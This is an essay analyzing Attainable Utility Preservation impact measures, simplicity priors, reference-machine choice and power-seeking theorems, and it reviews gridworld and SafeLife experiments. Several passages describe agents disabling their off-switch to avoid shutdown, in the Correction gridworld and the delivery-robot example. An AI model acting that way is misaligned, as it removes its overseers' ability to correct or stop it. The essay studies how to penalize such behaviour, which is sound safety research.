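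Some goals surely have short descriptions, such as "Keep the battery above half", which is short on most reference machines people would choose. Shah had earlier argued that an agent with an explicitly represented utility function would probably be goal-driven, because such a function has to be relatively simple and simple functions seem especially likely to produce goal-directed behaviour. But when another participant tried to compare the shortest program overall with the shortest for a goal that people would endorse, Turner pointed out that the shortest overall is probably a constant function, which favours neither power nor its absence and stays the same under every permutation.

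### Short programs that reward an action

In the exchange with Ofer, Turner gave a different reason why a simplicity prior wouldn't overturn his results for goals over action-observation histories. A short program can assign a score of 1 if the agent takes a given action at a given step and 0 otherwise. Such a program exists for any action and step, though later steps take slightly more bits, so programs of reasonable length can make any sequence of actions optimal. He concluded that simplicity changes the results for these goals quantitatively but not qualitatively.

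According to these results, such goals give agents no general tendency to seek power, so Turner was arguing against the idea that simplicity restores what equal weights lose. However, the number of bits needed to specify a long action sequence isn't negligible. An arbitrary sequence of 50 actions with four options each takes 100 bits to list, while "always flip the second pixel" takes few bits at any length. A simplicity prior would therefore make agents repeat actions more than equal weights would, but it wouldn't necessarily make them more inclined to stay alive.

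The argument is about what agents with these goals would do, so it is less damaging to AUP, which measures only how attainable the goals are. A robot can turn left at step three whether or not it has just burned down a building, so the goal "turn left at step three" has an attainable utility of 1 either way and adds nothing to the penalty. However much weight goals about the robot's own actions have, they add 0 to both the penalty and the unit, and the scaled penalty stays the same. As with indifferent goals, the exception is shutdown, which reduces the attainable utility of all these goals to 0.

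### Air molecules and other irrelevant goals

The remaining weight is on goals about observations. Krakovna, who made the earlier prediction about random goals and air molecules, wrote under Turner's 2018 post that AUP seemed likely to give most of its weight to goals irrelevant to humans, and that she knew of no way to avoid this without bringing in human values. The following year, she put irrelevant factors first in a list of her concerns about impact measures. She expected heat dissipation, convection currents and the positions of air molecules to dominate the measure in the real world.

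Turner replied in 2018 with a conjecture, based on power as a common currency, that the agent's ability to achieve goals unrelated to ours changes in step with our ability to achieve our own. Krakovna said that after several readings she still didn't see why a random set of goals would work.

A simplicity prior gives little weight to a goal about any single air molecule. A room of 50 cubic metres contains about 2^90 molecules, so a program needs about 90 bits to specify one. But opening a window moves all of them, and 2^90 goals that each need 90 extra bits have the same total weight as one goal without those bits. The large number of air molecules therefore isn't enough to make them negligible under the prior.

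Attainable utility gives a better reason to ignore them. Suppose a goal scores 1 if a certain molecule is in the left half of the room an hour from now. The agent can't steer the molecule, so its chance of achieving the goal is about 1/2 whether or not it opens the window, and the goal adds nothing to the penalty. Krakovna herself argued that an agent can preserve its options even in a chaotic world, where every action leads to different states. Breaking a vase, for example, makes "there is a vase" harder to achieve however the air moves. She expected chaos not to be a problem once someone found a set of goals that irrelevant factors don't dominate.

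Irrelevant things that the agent can control are harder to dismiss. A computer warms its room, so an agent that can choose when to run its computations has some control over the last digit on a thermometer. "The last digit is 7" is a very short program, probably much shorter than one that recognises an injured person in a camera image. The attainable utility for that goal changes whenever an action affects the agent's control of the heat. Another participant in the 2019 discussion was similarly concerned that any plan which involves turning on a computer changes the weather and, eventually, which people are born. He found it hard to see how impact measures could work without a representation very close to the one people use to compare the value of different worlds.

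### Does AUP need a picture of the world?

Krakovna also thought Turner had been too quick to call AUP representation-agnostic. She wrote that the measure depends strongly on the set of goals and on the environment model, and that people have to express both in terms of states of the world. Turner's own examples included the goal of reaching the closet.

Turner answered that these goals technically reward the observations that the closet produces, and that he had mentioned states only for clarity. A goal takes a history as input, so nobody has to divide the world into objects or decide which differences between states matter. Krakovna replied that the observations would be raw pixels or something similar, but that a real system would compute its goals and model from higher-level features, and the choice of features would affect the result. Turner denied that the method needs such features.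 He said that some of the more complex goals will in effect evaluate a model of the world, but that others, such as "remain activated for the whole period", require only a prediction of what the agent will observe.

The AUP penalty can be defined without an ontology, as Turner says, but its weights still depend on how the observations are encoded. Suppose two robots have the same camera, but one stores raw images and the other stores them in a losslessly compressed format. If programs that convert between the formats take at most 50,000 bits, any goal's complexity differs between the robots by at most about 50,000 bits. The difference can be large for a particular goal, since reading the top-left pixel is trivial in a raw image but may require decompressing the whole file in the other format. The invariance theorem gives the same kind of bound for programming languages. Changing how observations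 are represented has the same effect as changing the reference machine, so AUP is ontology-invariant only to the extent that it is machine-invariant.

If a format loses information, the two robots no longer have the same goals. A camera that outputs a list of recognised objects makes "the vase is standing" a very short program and removes every goal about single pixels. Most people would call that an improvement, but whoever trained the recogniser decided which objects are on the list.

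### Counting states

The impact measure that Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, relative reachability, depends on representation more openly. It penalises an agent for making states harder to reach than they would have been. In its simplest form, with R(s) for the probability that the agent could reach state s if it tried, the penalty is

    average over all states s of max(0, R(s) after doing nothing − R(s) after the action)

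This measure is close to AUP with an equally weighted goal "reach s" for each state s, except that it counts only losses. Krakovna pointed out that one could change either measure to match the other in this respect.

The penalty for an action can depend heavily on what counts as a state, as an invented example shows. A robot can be in any of three rooms, and a vase in one of them is either intact or broken, which makes six states. The robot can reach all six while the vase is intact, and the penalty is the fraction it can no longer reach after acting. Breaking the vase removes the three states in which it is intact, for a penalty of 0.5. Locking itself out of one room instead removes two states, for a penalty of 0.33. Suppose a finer description of the same building distinguishes 99 ways the fragments could lie, all of which the robot can arrange. There are now 300 states, and breaking the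 vase still removes only three, so its penalty falls to 0.01. The penalty for losing the room is still 0.33, so the finer description reverses which action is penalized more.

A simplicity prior limits this effect. Suppose describing one arrangement of fragments takes log2(99), or about 6.6, more bits than describing an intact vase. The 99 goals about fragments then together weigh as much as the single goal about the intact vase. For each room, breaking the vase removes half of the weight, as it did before anyone counted the arrangements separately. The cancellation that defeated Shah's argument is useful here because it keeps a category from gaining weight merely by being subdivided.

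The same problem with counting arises in Turner's theorems. One participant in the discussions noted that a modeller could describe Pac-Man with only three states (the start, a ghost that eats the player, and living happily ever after), so that staying alive would no longer offer more options than dying. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, turns this into a dilemma. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave, where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. For example, if an agent has eight outcomes available by staying active and 72 in Dreamland, all with independent random scores, 90% of goals favour Dreamland.

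Defenders of the theorem can accept this, but then they also have an easy way to make agents harmless. Or they can reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the Dreamland states are much alike and value them similarly, which Thorstad finds plausible. But then we can no longer infer much about what agents will do from the number of states, and the original argument about shutdown loses its support. A simplicity prior leads to the second answer without assuming sophistication, because a short program can't give 72 sheep-counting states 72 unrelated scores. The prior's defenders then have to argue from the content of simple goals, as Ofer's objection also requires.

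### Which distribution over goals?

Recent philosophical work on power-seeking mostly makes assumptions that a simplicity prior violates. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* uses "randomly generated" goals to represent ignorance about what an agent wants. It requires their distribution to be symmetric, meaning that swapping the utilities of two outcomes never makes a goal more or less likely, and regular, meaning that every region of possible utility functions with positive volume has positive probability. A simplicity prior isn't symmetric, because "reach outcome 1" is usually shorter than "reach outcome 7,391,482". It isn't regular either, because it puts all its weight on computable goals, which are so sparse among possible goals that they have no volume. The paper's partial defence of power-seeking therefore doesn't carry over to the simplicity-weighted sum.

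Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also selects an agent's desires at random. He finds that instrumental rationality then favours choices that leave less to chance and choices that preserve the agent's present desires. According to Thorstad, Gallow's results support only one other bias, towards keeping options open, which falls short of a bias towards power. In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow said that objections should target his probability distribution over desires, and he asked critics which distribution they would use instead. An obvious answer is a simplicity prior, but that also requires choosing a reference machine.

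Thorstad calls the reliance on such distributions "designer neutrality" and thinks it leads to the wrong conclusions. Someone who meets an old lady could help, mug, insult or murder her. Most permutations of the true moral values favor one of the other actions over helping, but that is no reason to expect a moderately decent person to harm her. The agent's actual values matter, and designers influence them.

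Thorstad's objection applies with particular force to Turner's claim that most permuted versions of a simplicity prior favour power. Thorstad notes that an agent with fixed beliefs about its rewards acts on those beliefs, whatever it would do under permuted ones. An AUP agent likewise uses the one goal prior its designers chose. With a finite horizon, the permuted priors are simplicity priors on other reference machines. Given a machine U, we can build another that runs every program as U does and then swaps the scores of certain histories. The simplicity prior on the new machine is a permuted version of the prior on U. A result about most permuted priors is therefore a result about most reference machines in this family, and it does not show whether the designers' own machine is in the majority.

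Turner and Prasad Tadepalli later dropped another assumption, that agents are optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) covers many kinds of decision-making, including random choice and learned behaviour, and finds that retargetability is enough to cause power-seeking tendencies. Roughly, a decision procedure is retargetable if changing its parameters can redirect it towards other outcomes. But the paper's predictions are still about most settings of the parameters, so anyone who applies them has to decide how likely each setting is.

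Thorstad's more recent paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, also questions whether simple goals are realistic. Thorstad grants that rewards could go dramatically wrong if people had to write them as simple instructions, such as curing cancer as quickly as possible. But language models already recognise many of the considerations that such an instruction leaves out, and Thorstad sees no reason to assume that a superintelligent agent would need its goals in so primitive a form. If so, a simplicity prior predicts poorly what future agents will want. AUP doesn't need that prediction to be accurate, because no agent has to pursue the goals in the penalty. Those goals only have to become more or less attainable when something important happens, and a goal nobody would ever have, such as keeping one light on, may do that quite well.

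## Attempts to fix the machine or cancel its influence

Even if a simplicity prior suits an impact measure, designers have to choose a reference machine for the prior. They can look for a machine that is easier to justify than the others, or for a rule that gives the same answer on every machine.

### Looking for a natural machine

Machine W, which gives a one-bit program to a goal of someone's choosing, seems obviously rigged. If a criterion excluded machines like W and left only machines that nearly agree, the choice among them would hardly matter. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the choice of machine one of the outstanding problems in algorithmic information theory. It adds that only a machine's outputs matter, not its construction, so choosing a machine amounts to choosing how to encode other machines as input. It may be easier to argue that an encoding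 is natural than that a machine is.

The most popular criterion is size, measured by the number of internal states and symbols a machine uses. *Simplicity via Provability for Universal Prefix-free Turing Machines* (Calude, 2009) lists universal machines with seven states and four symbols, five states and five symbols, and four states and six symbols. None of these has both fewer states and fewer symbols than another, and designers can trade states for symbols within limits. A machine with two states and three symbols is smaller than all of them on both counts, but it is universal only in a weaker sense, and there has been a dispute about whether it counts as universal.

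The invariance theorem can also fail for very small languages. In *Very simple Chaitin machines for concrete AIT*, Stay examines Iota, a language with a single built-in function. An Iota program is a string of 0s and 1s that must describe a complete tree, and most strings don't. Stay's formula implies that about one string in 2^15 is a valid program at a length of a thousand bits, and about one in 2^30 at a million bits. Because valid programs keep getting rarer as length increases, no constant c bounds the extra length that Iota needs compared with a truly universal prefix-free machine. A designer who picks the smallest language may therefore lose even the theorem's loose bound on disagreement.

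Designers could instead require the reference machine to have short interpreters to and from common languages. Leike and Hutter reply that this only moves the choice to the standard machine. Some of their own bad machines would also meet the requirement. The machine behind a dogmatic prior with a threshold of 0.01 can run the standard machine's programs with seven extra bits. The interpreter in the other direction mostly has to describe the standard machine and the policy that AIXI will get stuck on, and a policy such as "do nothing" has a short description. Similarly, the requirement may exclude W if the goal it favours is complicated, but not if that goal is about one corner pixel.

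People could also agree on a machine. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes a "Schelling point" machine, which people would choose because they expect others to choose it too. Everyone could still write programs in a favourite language and translate them with an interpreter. According to the paper, the specific choice matters little if the machine has short interpreters for the machines used in the paper's proofs. That is reasonable for the paper's results, which are bounds up to a constant factor. AUP is much more sensitive to the choice, and the agreement would not include aliens.

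*The Limits of Mathematics* gives an idea of how large such constants are in practice. On its LISP-based universal machine, joining two programs into one that outputs a pair adds 56 bits, and a routine that reads a string with every bit doubled takes 140. These figures are overheads on one machine, not differences between two, but a machine with such a routine built in could avoid most of the overhead. Saving 56 bits multiplies a goal's weight by about 7 × 10^16.

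Calude proposes calling a universal machine simple if a standard formal theory can prove certain facts about it. One criterion is that Peano arithmetic, the usual theory of whole numbers, can prove that the machine is universal. Another is how many binary digits of the machine's halting probability standard set theory can determine. The halting probability is the chance that the machine halts when coin flips supply its program. These criteria can disagree, since Peano arithmetic can prove some machines universal even though set theory can determine at most the first digit of their halting probability. Provable universality also doesn't single out one machine. Calude reports that every halting probability of a universal machine is also the halting probability of a provably universal machine.

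Requiring a proof of universality also doesn't prevent rigging. If U is provably universal in Peano arithmetic, so is W, because W runs any program for U after skipping k ones. This works for any goal and any k, so two provably universal machines can differ by arbitrarily many bits.

*Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) suggests using the physical universe as the reference machine. The complexity of a message is then the volume of the smallest physical machine that can compute it. Aliens who share our physics would share our reference machine, which none of the other criteria guarantees. But designers would have to choose a unit of volume to turn volumes into weights, and halving the unit squares every weight. Turner also wanted intelligent patterns in the Game of Life to agree with us, but their physics is different from ours.

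### Averaging over machines

If there is no good reason to choose any one machine, perhaps one can average over all of them and give the natural ones more weight. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller tried to derive such weights from how easily machines emulate one another. A machine rigged like W, whose one-bit program prints the results of a million coin tosses, needs only one bit to emulate an ordinary machine, while the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to emulate the rigged one. Müller hoped that unnatural machines are generally hard to emulate.

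He considered a random walk over universal machines. At each step the current machine reads a random bit, which affects what it does with the rest of its input, so from then on it behaves like some other machine. If only one of the two bits leads to a universal machine, the walk follows that bit. If the walk spent a stable fraction of its time at each machine, those fractions could serve as weights.

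Müller proved that there are no such fractions. He built an infinite sequence of universal machines, M1, M2, M3, ..., in which Mi reads i bits. If the bits are all 0, it turns into an ordinary universal machine. Otherwise, it turns into the next machine in the sequence. The chance of leaving the sequence is 1/2 at M1, 1/4 at M2 and 1/8 at M3, and it shrinks so quickly that a walk starting at M1 has about a 29% chance of never leaving. Because the walk can keep moving to new machines forever, the fraction of time it spends at any given machine goes to 0.

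The method does work for some smaller sets of machines. In Müller's example, every machine in the set resets to the same universal machine whenever a certain word appears in its input. If the word has three bits, that universal machine gets a weight of at least 1/8. But someone has to choose the word and the machine, and Müller showed that no set is uniquely natural. Scrambling the outputs of all the machines in a working set in the same way, say by swapping 10111 with 01000, gives another set that works just as well.

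He interprets this scrambling as renaming the objects that the strings describe, and argues that every attempt to remove machine-dependence will face the same ambiguity and must fail. His theorems cover only the random walk, so the general claim is less certain. A version of it is easy to derive for goals, though. With a finite horizon and rounded scores, there are finitely many goals, each a table of scores. Suppose an average over machines gives each machine the same weight as any version of it with the tables scrambled. Every table then has the same average weight. This is the uniform prior, under which a flickering pixel has as much impact as the destruction of a city. An average over machines is therefore useful only if it favours some machines over others.

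An average that favours some machines amounts to choosing a single reference machine. Young proves that a weighted average of the Solomonoff priors of all universal machines is itself the prior of one universal machine, as long as the weights are positive and a program can approximate them from below. The theorem is about priors over sequences, not goals, but averaging in the delivery robot example also replaces the choice of machine with a choice of weights. If U and V count equally, "vase" and "hall" each have an average weight of 5/16. With a budget of N = 10, the scaled penalty is 1 for the short way and 0.71 for the long way, so the robot goes the long way. If V counts three times as much as U, the scaled penalties are 0.70 and 0.75, and the robot takes the short way past the vase.

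### The language the agent already uses

One can also admit that the choice of language matters and argue that some languages are better than others. The philosopher Jon Williamson took this position in 2010 about inductive logic, where the probability of a hypothesis can depend on the language used to state it. He defended using an agent's own language, arguing that it gives the agent some information about its world. To apply this to AUP, designers would pick a machine that has short programs for the things the agent has words for.

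A machine built around English has some appeal because it would give vases more weight than most pixels. English has a short word for a vase but none for the 530,211th pixel of a camera image, presumably because people often need to mention vases. Ray Solomonoff also thought that the choice of machine should reflect what someone already knows. According to *Ultimate Intelligence Part I*, he found an objective universal device but dismissed it because it contained no prior information.

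I think the defence works better for beliefs than for goals. A language that helps an agent predict its world needn't have short names for what people would mind losing. A delivery robot that develops its own vocabulary may have many terms for corridors and parcels but none for a poisonous gas. Designers could require a human language, but then the weights would reflect human interests, and the measure would no longer be value-agnostic.

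Aliens with a different language wouldn't agree with us about impact either. Suppose "the pebbles are in a heap" takes 40 bits on a machine built around English and 12 bits on one built around the language of Turner's Pebblehoarders. The Pebblehoarders then give this goal 2^28 (about 270 million) times as much weight as we do. An action that turns the pebbles into obsidian can therefore have a huge impact by their measure and almost none by ours. This kind of impact is what Turner calls value impact rather than objective impact.

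Designers would also have to freeze the language. If the agent keeps learning words, the measured impact of the same action can change over time. An agent that could coin its own words might lower its penalties by giving short names to goals its plans don't affect, leaving less weight for the goals they do affect.

### The worst case over all machines

Designers can avoid choosing a machine by giving each action the largest penalty it has on any machine. This maximum is machine-invariant by definition and easy to estimate.

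Let D(a) be the largest change that action a makes in the attainable utility of any single goal. On every machine the goals' weights add up to at most 1, so the penalty can't exceed D(a). But there is also a machine like W that gives the most affected goal a one-bit program and so a weight of 1/2. Therefore

    D(a)/2 ≤ worst-case penalty(a) ≤ D(a)

(If no goal changes the most, one can use goals whose changes come as close to D(a) as one likes.) *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) mentions a more extreme case, in which every string has an optimal interpreter that gives it a complexity of 0. A prefix-free machine can't have an empty program alongside others, because the empty program is a prefix of them all. The shortest possible program therefore has one bit, which explains the factor of two.

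D(a) is close to 1 for nearly every action whose effects the agent could later observe. Suppose the robot with eight possible futures starts a fire that it could see in only one of them. Some goal scores 1 if the robot sees exactly what it would see in that future and 0 otherwise. The robot can achieve this goal for certain if it starts the fire and can't achieve it at all if it does nothing, so D is 1. The same is true of repainting the wall, making the pixel flicker and destroying the city. These actions all have worst-case penalties between 1/2 and 1, while moving the box that the robot will never see again has a penalty of 0. Even equal weights distinguished the fire from the flicker, but full invariance gives nearly the same result as Shah's constant penalty.

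Chance can make D smaller. In the example with the coloured light, D is 0.3 for the action that shifts the probabilities by 0.3, and 0.01 for the one that shifts them by 0.01. The worst case then measures how reliably one could tell from the agent's record that it acted, which has little to do with harm. Over a long time, even small shifts in probability can be detected reliably. Suppose an action raises the chance of a high thermometer reading from 50% to 51% at every step, independently of the other steps, and the robot can't otherwise affect the readings. For the goal that more than 50.5% of the readings over 100,000 steps are high, the attainable utility is about 0.999 after the action and 0.001 after the null action, so D is again almost 1.

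A compromise is to take the worst case only over machines on which every goal's complexity is within c bits of its complexity on some machine U. An action's worst-case penalty is then at most 2^c times its penalty on U. Suppose that on U the penalty is 2^(−35) for the flicker and 2^(−12) for destroying the city. With c = 10, the flicker's worst-case penalty is at most 2^(−25), while the city's is still at least 2^(−12). Once c reaches 23, the bound no longer guarantees that the city's penalty is larger. The result also depends on U. If the designers start from a machine on which the two penalties are swapped, the same calculation with c = 10 gives the flicker the larger penalty.

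### Accepting only agreed comparisons

Designers could instead name a set of machines and say that one action has more impact than another only if it does so on every machine in the set. This gives a partial order, in which some pairs of actions are unranked. *Realism about the external world* applies a similarly strict standard to its predictions, but it can use long-run results. For example, as a run of 1s gets longer, the probability that the next bit is 1 approaches 1 on every universal machine. Comparisons of impact have no such limit, so how often the machines agree depends on which ones are in the set.

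Suppose the delivery robot can take the short way at full speed or slowly. At full speed, it lowers the attainable utility of "vase" by 0.6 and of "hall" by 0.1, as before. Driving slowly is safer for the vase but uses slightly more battery, so the changes are 0.3 for "vase" and 0.15 for "hall". A third machine, T, gives "vase" a program one bit longer than V does.

| | Machine U | Machine V | Machine T |
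|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of "vase" and "hall" | 1/2, 1/8 | 1/8, 1/2 | 1/16, 1/2 |
| Penalty at full speed | 0.3125 | 0.125 | 0.0875 |
| Penalty when driving slowly | 0.169 | 0.113 | 0.094 |

Whether the short way has more impact than the long way depends on whether the machine is U or V, but driving fast has more impact than driving slowly on both. The same is true of the two speeds on any machine that gives "vase" more than a sixth of the weight of "hall". T gives it only an eighth, so the two speeds have no agreed ranking if the set includes T. Adding a machine to the set can remove a comparison that held on every machine, but it cannot create one.

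The impact budget can work in the same way if the robot may take an action only when the action's scaled penalty is below 1 on every machine in the set. With N = 10 and the set {U, V}, this rules out the short way at either speed, because the scaled penalties on U are 1.92 and 1.04. The long way has scaled penalties of 0.62 and 0.77, so the robot takes it, and the designers don't have to decide between U and V. I think this is the most useful repair, at least for a small set of machines.

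The constraint gets much stricter as the set of machines grows. If the set contains every universal machine, the robot may take only actions that change the attainability of each computable goal at most ten times as much as making a paperclip does. If making a paperclip doesn't change the attainability of some goal, a permitted action can't change it either, so hardly any useful action would be permitted.

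A partial order also gives the agent no number to subtract from its reward. The agent could choose whichever permitted action best serves its goal, but it would then have no reason to prefer a permitted action with almost no impact to one just under the budget. To give it such a reason, designers need another rule for pairs of actions on which the machines disagree.

All machines within c bits of U agree on which of two actions has more impact whenever the actions' penalties on U differ by a factor of more than 2^(2c). In the example above, the penalty for destroying the city is 2^23 times the penalty for the flicker, so every machine within 11 bits of U agrees that destroying the city has more impact. If c were in the hundreds, which is Kolmogorov's figure, the guarantee would cover few pairs of actions, if any.

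## The case for chosen goals and agent-relative impact

When Turner moved from theory to experiments, he and his co-authors used no reference machine and instead gave the agent a short list of equally weighted goals. The resulting agents did much less damage than ordinary ones, which suggests that an impact measure can be useful without being universal.

### Random goals in five small worlds

*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) tests AUP in five gridworlds where the agent can move up, down, left or right, or do nothing.

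- In Options, the direct way to the goal pushes a crate into a corner, where it stays for good.
- In Damage, the direct way bumps into a pacing human.
- In Correction, the episode ends within two steps unless the agent disables its off-switch.
- In Offset, the agent earns its reward by saving a vase from the end of a conveyor belt, and it shouldn't put the vase back afterwards.
- In Interference, a pallet is moving towards a human, and the agent shouldn't block it.

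The agent received 1 for finishing its task. The researchers subtracted 2 for the side effect, but the agent never saw that part of the score.

For each trial, they drew the penalty's goals at random, thirty by default. Each goal gave every state of the grid a score between 0 and 1, with no preference for simple patterns. The agent first learned by trial and error, over 6,000 short episodes, how well it could do on each goal, which is its attainable utility for that goal. The penalty was the total change in these attainable utilities, divided by their total after the null action and multiplied by 0.67.

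The comparison included an ordinary learner with no penalty, relative reachability, and several variants of AUP. Standard AUP compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. One variant compares it with the starting state, and another ("inaction") with what would have happened if the agent had never acted. A third penalises only losses of attainable utility, and a fourth ("model-free") doesn't plan ahead.

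| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Model-free AUP | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Starting-state AUP | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Inaction AUP | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
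| Losses-only AUP | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |

The failures of the AUP variants have little to do with their goals. The losses-only agent disables the off-switch because staying on makes nothing less attainable. The inaction agent puts the vase back on the belt because the vase would have broken had the agent done nothing, so an intact vase keeps adding to the penalty. Relative reachability uses very different goals, one for reaching each state. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five tests if it adopted AUP's baseline and also penalised gains, but they didn't test that version. If they are right, two quite different goal priors lead to the same results in these worlds.

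They did vary the number of goals, and found that five random ones were enough. They argued that if the attainable utilities of unrelated goals weren't correlated, one would have to draw an enormous number of goals before finding one that resembled "don't have side effects". This is the best evidence so far for Turner's idea of power as a common currency.

The success of random goals in these worlds is consistent with the earlier result that equal weights give a flickering pixel the same penalty as the destruction of a city, because these worlds contained no flickering pixels. Each had only a few dozen states, and the designers had decided what a state records. Suppose a patient agent can reach 40 states and stay in the one that scores highest, and that pushing the crate into the corner leaves the agent only 20. Its average best score on a random goal falls from 40/41 to 20/21, a loss of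 0.023. Now suppose the states record, instead of the crate, a scratch on the floor that the agent can make once and never remove. If making the scratch also reduces the reachable states from 40 to 20, the penalty is again 0.023. Random goals protected the crate because the designers had included it in the states and left scratches out.

### One learned goal in SafeLife

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied AUP to SafeLife, a set of game levels based on the Game of Life, with billions of states and patterns of cells that change by themselves. The agent earned reward for keeping grey cells alive in marked areas in three of the tasks, and for removing red cells in the fourth. The levels also contained fragile green patterns that did not affect the reward. The side-effect score measured how far the green cells ended up from where they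 would have been without the agent.

The game had billions of states, so the researchers couldn't give each one its own random score. They had the agent move at random for 100,000 steps to collect images of the game, then trained an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses and reconstructs images, to reduce each image to a single number. Raising this number was the only goal used in the penalty, regardless of what the number represented. The agent spent a million steps learning to raise it, then learned its real task under the penalty.

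The main comparison was with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, trained on the same tasks without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects, as a share of PPO's | Reward, compared with PPO's |
|---|---|---|
| Grey cells, easy version (append-still-easy) | 28% | higher |
| Grey cells, more green patterns (append-still) | 63% | lower |
| Grey cells, with cells that spawn at random (append-spawn) | 39% | 111% |
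| Removing red cells (prune-still-easy) | about 75% | about equal |

A cruder penalty, applied for every cell that differed from its initial value, reduced side effects more in the red-cell task and in append-still. But the agent earned less reward with this penalty, and in append-spawn it usually earned none.

The SafeLife experiments also give some direct evidence about the choice of goal. In one condition the researchers replaced the autoencoder with a random projection, which is a randomly weighted sum of the brightness of the parts of a blurred image. In append-spawn this goal removed 48% of PPO's side effects, compared with 61% for the autoencoder's goal. In the red-cell task it removed none. Both goals came from the same images and neither contained any information about green cells, but the autoencoder's goal gave a much safer agent.

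In SafeLife, agents did worse with four or eight goals than with one, although more goals had meant fewer side effects in the gridworlds. Turner and colleagues found that goals based on a richer summary of the image were harder to learn, so some agents may have worked with poor estimates of what they could attain. Agents using the random projection may have had the same problem. The experiments show that results depend on the goals an agent uses, but they can't separate the effect of the goals from the effect of learning them badly.

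They also can't show that AUP works for an arbitrary goal prior. The gridworld goals scored states that the designers had listed, and the SafeLife goals scored blurred pictures of a game in which nearly everything visible matters to play. No goal could depend on the irrelevant air molecules that worried Krakovna, because no state or picture contained any. Neither paper used a simplicity prior, so neither tested the effect of changing the reference machine.

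Turner and colleagues themselves suggested choosing goals more deliberately in settings where the agent can't see everything. A designer could train an agent to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets with the factory's equipment, and keep what it learned about how attainable each goal is. An agent with a more ambitious task would then incur a penalty for breaking vases, making messes or damaging equipment. The designer wouldn't have to list the individual side effects, but would still have to decide that vases and widgets belong in the training.

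### Impact on whom?

Turner went further in an August 2019 comment on Barnett's overview of impact measures, writing that "Introducing AUP over all utility functions was a mistake" and calling it a red herring. He now described AUP in terms of the agent's own goal, so a paperclip-making agent would be penalized for becoming more or less able to make paperclips.

In the comment, Turner was replying to a reader who took AUP to be a way of keeping as many goals as possible achievable, in the hope that the human one is among them. Turner replied that an AI may be able to do the right thing without our being able to make it do so. A thief who has stolen your television could easily give it back, but that doesn't mean you can make him.

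A month later Turner began a series of essays called *Reframing Impact*, in which he asked why people consider some events a big deal. In *Deducing Impact*, Turner (2019) wrote that impact is "in the eye of the beholder", since a traffic jam matters a great deal to a late commuter but hardly at all to anyone else. On this account, an event has an impact on someone if it changes how well they can get what they want. His earlier distinction between value impact and objective impact then separates two kinds of change for an agent. A promotion, for example, has value impact because you care about the new position, and objective impact because the extra money is useful for many things.

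The account rejects the idea that impact is how much the state of the world changes. Turner gives the example of jumbling stars that nobody can ever reach, which would change the world's state enormously but make no difference to us. He also imagines someone who receives a $20,000 bonus but has no idea what anything is made of. The bonus would feel just as important to them as to someone who knows physics, so the feeling can't depend much on a detailed description of matter. However, he requires the agent's picture of the world to be rich enough to represent what it cares about.

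I find this convincing as an account of what people mean by "a big deal". It also means that humans, aliens and patterns in the Game of Life don't have to agree about every action, because an action can matter to one of them and not to another. Turner later noted on his list of desiderata that he no longer endorses this way of grading impact measures, and referred readers to *Reframing Impact*.

But designers still have to decide whose attainable utility to measure. Using the agent's own goal, as in the paperclip example, avoids the choice of a goal prior, but the delivery robot shows a drawback. Suppose there is a 30% chance that someone will switch the robot off before it arrives, so its attainable utility for delivering the parcel is 0.7. Disabling the off-switch raises this to 1, a change of 0.3 that can be penalized. Breaking the vase doesn't change the robot's ability to deliver the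 parcel, so the penalty for breaking it is 0 unless people respond by switching the robot off. Such an agent-relative measure addresses power-seeking but may not penalize the side effects that the gridworlds were built to test.

Designers could instead measure what humans can attain. Shah objected that penalizing any change in this would be "pretty bad", because the AI would never help us do anything. Turner answered that people's approval makes help and harm less symmetric, since an agent that expects people to switch it off when they dislike its actions has less reason to avoid helping them than to avoid harming them.

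### The bucket of water

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, used a thought experiment to argue that any such measure needs some information about what people value. A robot has to cross a shallow pool, and at the edge stands a bucket of water with a slightly different balance of salts from the pool's. The robot can cross fastest by kicking the bucket into the pool.

Whether the robot can undo this depends on what people care about. If they care only about having a bucket of water, the robot can refill it from the pool. If someone has balanced the salts for an industrial process, restoring the mixture takes a lot of work. And if it is the water from the last bath that someone's husband took before he died, nothing can restore it. Armstrong added that the robot can't simply avoid the bucket to be safe. Almost every action does something irreversible that matters a great deal for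 some possible goal, so a robot that avoided all such actions would never act. (The worst case over all reference machines has the same defect.)

Turner replied that AUP isn't meant to determine what it means for people to be minimally affected. Kicking the bucket changes how attainable most goals are, and he saw no real risk in the agent leaving the bucket alone. He also thought that asking which molecules count misses the point, because AUP is supposed to keep the agent from taking power away from us, so that we can still get it to do what we want.

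A commenter defended AUP for the industrial case. For most goals, a refilled bucket with the same salts is as good as the original, so the loss is roughly what it takes to make the mixture again. A rare mixture would therefore get a higher penalty than a common one, without any reference to human preferences. Another commenter pointed out that the consequences can differ even if the buckets look the same. If a slightly wrong mixture would make a nuclear reactor explode, a robot that predicts the explosion has a good reason to leave the bucket alone.

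Neither argument helps with the bathwater. Suppose the robot would make the same observations, with the same probabilities, whether or not the water had sentimental value. Kicking the bucket then changes each computable goal's attainable utility by the same amount in both cases. So for any reference machine and goal prior, the penalty is the same in both cases, even though the right choice differs. No choice of weights can fix this if the same weights are used in both. The widow could make the cases different by shouting at the robot or switching it off, but then the robot would be responding to her values.

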